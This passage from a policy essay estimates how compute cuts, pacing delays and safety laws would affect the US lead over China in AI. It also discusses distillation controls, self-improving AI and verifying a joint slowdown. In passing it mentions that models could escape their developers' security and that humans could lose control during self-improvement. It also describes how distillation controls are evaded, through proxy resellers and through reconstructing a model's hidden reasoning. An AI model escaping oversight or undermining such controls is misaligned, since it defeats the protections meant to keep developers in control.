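The United States would probably keep its lead after a six-month delay even in the worst case, though the public could hardly tell that it was ahead. The delay would have to exceed seven months to give Chinese laboratories the best released model if they didn't depend on American releases at all, and 13 months if they depended on them as much as IFP estimates. Either way, the United States would still have stronger unreleased models, provided that nobody stole them.

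A cut in research compute reduces the real lead. Halving American compute removes one doubling, or 3.25 months. The remaining lead then depends on how much the follower still gains from following. The most pessimistic assumption is that this gain stays at 6.5 months. But a laboratory has less to learn from a leader that is only slightly ahead, so it may be more realistic to assume that following keeps recovering half of the lead that compute provides, as it does now.

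| American research compute | Lead from compute alone | Lead if following recovers 6.5 months | Lead if following recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Cut by half | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| Cut by three-quarters | 6.5 months | none | 3.25 months |
| Cut by seven-eighths | 3.25 months | China 3.25 months ahead | 1.6 months |

This agrees with ChinaTalk's conclusion that such limits would eliminate a significant part of the lead but probably not all of it. But the result depends heavily on how much time a doubling of compute is worth. Astral Codex Ten estimates that ten times as much compute is worth one to two years, or roughly 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling. At the upper end, halving research compute would eliminate a seven-month lead if the gains from following stayed the same.

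The length of a cut in compute also matters, because the lead would change gradually. Parrack estimates that a laboratory with 3.5 times as much compute does research about 1.9 times as fast, so speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. A leading American laboratory that halved its research compute would still be about 1.3 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart, and it could cut about 70% before the two were equally fast. If it cut more than that, or if the Chinese laboratory made up the difference by following the American one, the lead would start to shrink, but it would shrink much less in three months than in three years.

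Parrack also argues that a lead in compute matters more than a lead in models. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, having nine times as much compute would let the United States run about nine times as many AI workers, including defenders against cyberattacks. If China put half its compute into research and American laboratories together matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute as China left for everything else. This is a good reason not to treat parity in models as defeat. But having more AI workers helps most with work that can be divided up, and nine weaker models might all miss a software flaw that one stronger model finds.

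The same figures show that the United States can gain little time by slowing down alone. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Even one year is longer than the measured lead, so American companies could take that long without falling behind only if Chinese laboratories also slowed down, either because they had less to copy or because their government agreed to it.

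### Ordinary safety rules

Most of the safety laws American politicians have fought over would cost much less than any of this. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and similar proposals call for safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protections and tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the tests might cost a developer $25 million, or about 0.1% of the cost of training a leading model. People at AI laboratories told its writer that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total nearer to 1%. A further round of rules, with outside audits and location checks on chips, might add another 1%.

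A 2% increase in cost would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8. At 3.25 months per doubling, that is a loss of about three days. If the rules instead add 10%, five times the estimate, the loss is about two weeks. A loss of four and a half months would require ten separate rules that each added 10%.

The 1% figure is an informed guess by a writer who sympathises with the safety movement and asked an unspecified number of insiders, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the rules to threaten America's lead. The rules might even help protect that lead. SB 53 makes developers disclose how they protect their model weights, and measures that stop a model from escaping also make it harder for spies to break in. Location checks would make chips harder to smuggle.

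The burden of a rule that makes companies wait should be measured in time, not as a percentage of training costs. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model in their own research. This might cost little money, but if each generation of models had to wait and depended on the one before, two such delays could use up most of a seven-month lead. In his November essay, Amodei lists risk assessments, audits and speed limits on self-improvement among his principles for a law. The first two belong with the ordinary rules. Calling all three a gift to China overlooks the fact that risk assessments and audits would delay companies by days, while speed limits could delay them by months.

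The Colorado AI Act of 2024 makes schools, hospitals and businesses assess every year whether the AI they use discriminates. Astral Codex Ten argues that such rules slow AI adoption, an area where China is stronger, and could matter more to the contest with China than tests of frontier models.

### How the estimates could be wrong

Chinese laboratories may depend less on American ones than IFP thinks. They are inventive, especially DeepSeek, and more than half of the world's top AI researchers did their first degrees in China. ChinaTalk replies that laboratories with little compute can run fewer experiments and have no obvious reason to discover more, and that their discoveries spread to American companies too. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* examines other supposed Chinese advantages. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019,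 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but that doesn't make up for its lack of advanced chips. These are good reasons to doubt that China would suddenly surge ahead, but we can't tell from them how fast its laboratories would progress without American ones to follow.

If the new limits on rented compute and distillation work, and Chinese models fall much more than seven months behind during 2027, that would be some evidence that the estimates of how much they depend on American help are about right.

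The controls might fail. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%, and OpenAI says testers' success at recovering its models' hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. But resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. Coding is especially hard to protect because customers have to see the model's changes to the code, and a rival can check the result by running it.

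Supporters of pacing seldom mention how successful controls would change their case. Controls could lengthen the American lead from about seven months towards 13, which would let American companies delay for longer without losing it. But a Chinese laboratory that no longer learned from American models would also no longer slow down when American companies did.

China's own chips matter more if a slowdown lasts years rather than months. Lin cites analysts who expect Huawei's chips to fill part of the gap by 2027, though they expect Chinese models to fall further behind the leading American ones in the near term. Astral Codex Ten predicts that China won't overcome its chip shortage until the 2030s. A permanent speed limit on American AI that looks unlikely to give China the lead now might do so by then, so any law setting one would need a way to review it.

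Self-improving AI is the most serious difficulty. If AI doubled the speed of American research, an American laboratory would make 14 months of progress at the old rate in the seven months before a Chinese one reached the same point. If the speed kept rising, a short lead could become decisive, and a pause just before that point could be very damaging. Parrack expects self-improvement to favour the side with more compute, since it can run more AI researchers. The US would quickly lose that advantage if China stole the model doing the research, and frontier laboratories aren't on track to protect themselves against a state. He sees pacing as a chance to improve their security. Amodei most fears losing control at this same stage, so a delay then might do the most good as well as the most harm.

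Slowing down would cost American companies revenue, which they need to buy chips. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. ChinaTalk argues that the lost American sales wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese companies. That seems right if every American company delays by a few weeks, but less convincing if a long delay leaves customers choosing between an American model and a much cheaper Chinese one that is almost as good.

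### How large a lead is enough

When Qian visited Washington, several people told her that the United States should get further ahead first and would then feel comfortable slowing down. She asked how far ahead was far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Amodei's essay doesn't give a number either, since he wants the lead to be "as large as possible". Without one, supporters of an American lead can always put off the slowdown until the lead is a little longer. IFP's estimate suggests that even perfect controls on distillation would bring the lead only to about 13 months, near the bottom of the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for.

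Trying for more could also make China more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues argue that China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States could provoke it into doing so. Each side might then fear that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage, such as the ability to find its rival's nuclear missile submarines with AI. Some experts doubt that AI could ever do this reliably, but in a crisis the fear alone might make a government quicker to strike. AI capability is also harder to measure than a missile arsenal, so the two sides could easily disagree about who was ahead.

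Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But it criticizes Amodei for asserting the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrating it, and for leaving open how China would react to an overwhelming American lead. China's reaction so far has been hostile but not reckless. Kendra Schaefer, on the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, says Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Beijing now presents bans on distillation as an unfair trade practice.

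The New Indian Express describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute of a two-country race in which the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. In the model, the follower stops sprinting when it starts to see a catastrophe as more damaging, but cutting its chip supply doesn't make it stop. If this is right, showing Beijing what happened at Hugging Face might do more for a joint slowdown than another chip rule. The two approaches are compatible, but Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

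A joint slowdown would also need a way to check that both sides were complying. Amodei's model for a speed limit on AI self-improvement is SALT, the Cold War talks that capped American and Soviet missiles. A limit on self-improvement would be harder to verify than a cap on missiles. Satellites could count missile silos, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.
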